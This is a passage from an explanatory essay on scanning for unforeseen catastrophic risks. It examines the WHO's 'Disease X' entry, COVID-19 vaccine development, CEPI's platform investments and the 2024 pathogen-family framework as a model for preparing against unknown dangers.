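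But the characteristics come from hazards that experts already recognised, so a different kind of danger might lack them. A slow loss of human influence over the economy, for example, might not have the "rapid cascading impacts" on the list. Other characteristics, such as uncertainty and the need for governments to share responsibility, fit almost any large international problem, so they would do little to narrow a search.

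### Checking old scans against events

Conservation scientists ran a horizon scan in 2009 and reviewed it a decade later in *Ten Years On*. They found widespread effects from five of the 15 topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, moderate effects from six, and little effect from one. The other three had not emerged.

Eleven successes out of 15 is a good record, though the researchers were judging their own choices. The record also doesn't show how much the scan missed. If, for example, 44 issues became important to conservation over that decade, the scan found only a quarter of them. Researchers could test the scan more fully by following up the suggestions that the panel rejected and by asking people who had not seen the list to name the decade's most important developments.

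The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) reviews two decades of findings from its own series. The January 2020 edition came out about two weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency. Its respondents ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and did not put them among the ten most likely risks. Infectious diseases were already on the list, so a wider search would not have helped.

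Researchers cannot run a similar check for existential catastrophes, but they could test whether a scan identified smaller harms early and whether anyone acted on its warnings.

### An entry for an unknown disease

The WHO's approach grew out of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which caused more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths between 2014 and 2016. As Stauffer and colleagues recount, the WHO and the affected countries were slow to recognise and respond to the outbreak. Doctors had no licensed vaccine when it began, although researchers had been working on candidates for years. The WHO then drew up a short list of diseases that could cause an emergency and for which there were too few drugs or vaccines, so that research could start before the next outbreak.

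In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added "Disease X" to a list that included Ebola, Lassa fever and Zika. The entry represents the possibility of a serious international epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to cause human disease. The WHO wanted to encourage research that would be useful against known diseases and, as far as possible, against an unknown one, rather than to predict a particular disease.

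Vaccine platforms are the clearest example. A platform is a method of making vaccines that stays largely the same when the target changes. A messenger-RNA vaccine, for instance, carries genetic instructions for a viral protein. The body's cells make the protein, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Once scientists know a new virus's genetic sequence, they can write new instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. Researchers can also agree on clinical trial designs in advance and set up laboratories that can sequence an unfamiliar germ.

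### What COVID-19 tested

COVID-19 met the definition of Disease X because the virus that causes it was previously unknown. But the pandemic was a fairly easy test of preparation for the unknown, since the virus was closely related to the one that causes SARS. The WHO's list already named SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease. The January 2017 list had also included an entry for other dangerous coronavirus diseases. In 2018 the experts narrowed this entry to SARS, discussed whether to include the others, and advised researchers to keep watching them.

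The preparations that helped most came from work on known diseases. While studying MERS, American researchers had found a way to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech both used this discovery. Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of the new virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was released.

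Oxford University's vaccine also built on earlier work against MERS. Sarah Gilbert, who led its design, has said her team had already been planning how to respond to a Disease X, so the entry may have had some influence on their work. It could not have prompted the original MERS research, which began before 2018.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines, made a more direct bet on the unknown. Before the pandemic it had promised up to 53 million dollars to three platforms that could be used against a Disease X. None of them produced a vaccine that reached the public during the emergency:

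- The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it could cause false positives in HIV tests.
- Imperial College London decided in January 2021 not to take its vaccine into late-stage trials.
- CureVac, a German company, withdrew its vaccine in October 2021 after a large trial had found it only 48 per cent effective.

Three failures are weak evidence against the strategy, because most experimental vaccines fail. If each platform had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, all three would fail about half the time. But the failures make it hard to credit the Disease X entry with the vaccines that worked. CEPI had also planned to fund platforms of this kind before the WHO introduced the name, so even these projects existed only partly because of it.

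Preparation outside the laboratory often failed. Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong one, because its plans concentrated on one familiar disease, influenza. Stauffer and colleagues write that countries at first responded separately and shared too little information to contain the virus. A list of research priorities could do little about that, and it could not make rich countries share vaccines. Many poorer countries waited much longer for them.

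### From single diseases to families of viruses

In 2024 the WHO published a new framework that gives more attention to whole families of germs. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria, covering 1,652 pathogens. They named priority pathogens and also chose prototype pathogens, which researchers can study as representatives of a family. If scientists know which protein a vaccine should target in one member of a family, and which animals to test it in, they may be able to reuse that knowledge when a relative emerges. The work on MERS had shown that this could succeed.

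This approach does not always work so well. Yellow fever and dengue viruses belong to the same family. Doctors have had an excellent vaccine against yellow fever since the 1930s, but the first licensed dengue vaccine increased the risk of severe illness in people who had never had dengue. A new virus could also come from a family that nobody has studied closely, so the framework still allows for an unknown "Pathogen X".

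Newspapers have used the older name, Disease X, more loosely. In December 2024 they applied it to an unexplained illness in the Panzi district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Investigators found mainly malaria and common respiratory infections, made worse by malnutrition. The label drew attention to a possible new germ when the patients needed treatment for diseases doctors understood.

Listing a threat can help funders decide what to build but does not guarantee continued funding, and support for preparing against unknown diseases has since become less certain. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing dangerous germs, and the benefits of research on them, to a later annex. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 messenger-RNA vaccine projects worth nearly 500 million dollars and would favour other platforms.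 The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

### Why Disease X could guide research

Disease X and Bostrom's "something unforeseen" both stand for dangers that nobody has identified. Disease X is much easier to prepare for because planners know it would be an infectious disease.

| Question | Disease X | "Something unforeseen" |
|---|---|---|
| What would it harm? | The human body | Possibly the body, the climate, institutions or something else |
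| How would it spread? | By infection | Unknown |
| How would people notice it? | Unexplained illness, then genetic sequencing | No general method |
| What could they build in advance? | Vaccine platforms, tests and trial plans | Only general protection, such as the food stores of an all-hazards approach |
| Can they rehearse the response? | Yes, with a known germ | Only in part |

Knowing the kind of danger also makes some calculations possible. If R is the number of people each infected person infects on average, an outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If distancing cut R by 60 per cent, it would stop any outbreak that started with R below 2.5, because 40 per cent of 2.5 is 1. A planner can work this out without knowing which germ is spreading, but only if the danger is known to be an infection.

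Epidemiologists also have some basis for estimating how often unfamiliar germs appear, because they have a record of past ones such as Nipah virus, which emerged in 1998, SARS (2002) and MERS (2012). There is no comparable record for unforeseen risks in general.

Disease X has these advantages because it leaves out most unknown risks. It excludes new weapons, physical accidents and failures of government, and most of the epidemics it includes would fall far short of existential catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, or roughly 0.1 per cent of humanity. A disease would have to kill about a hundred times as many to reach their threshold for a global catastrophe, and even then most people would survive.

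Preparing for ordinary epidemics may also leave people without a defence against the worst ones. A mirror bacterium that infected people would fit the 2018 definition of Disease X, but none of the families in the 2024 framework would be a good model for it. Messenger-RNA vaccines would not work in the usual way, because human cells would build the bacterium's proteins from left-handed amino acids, while the bacterium itself would use right-handed ones.
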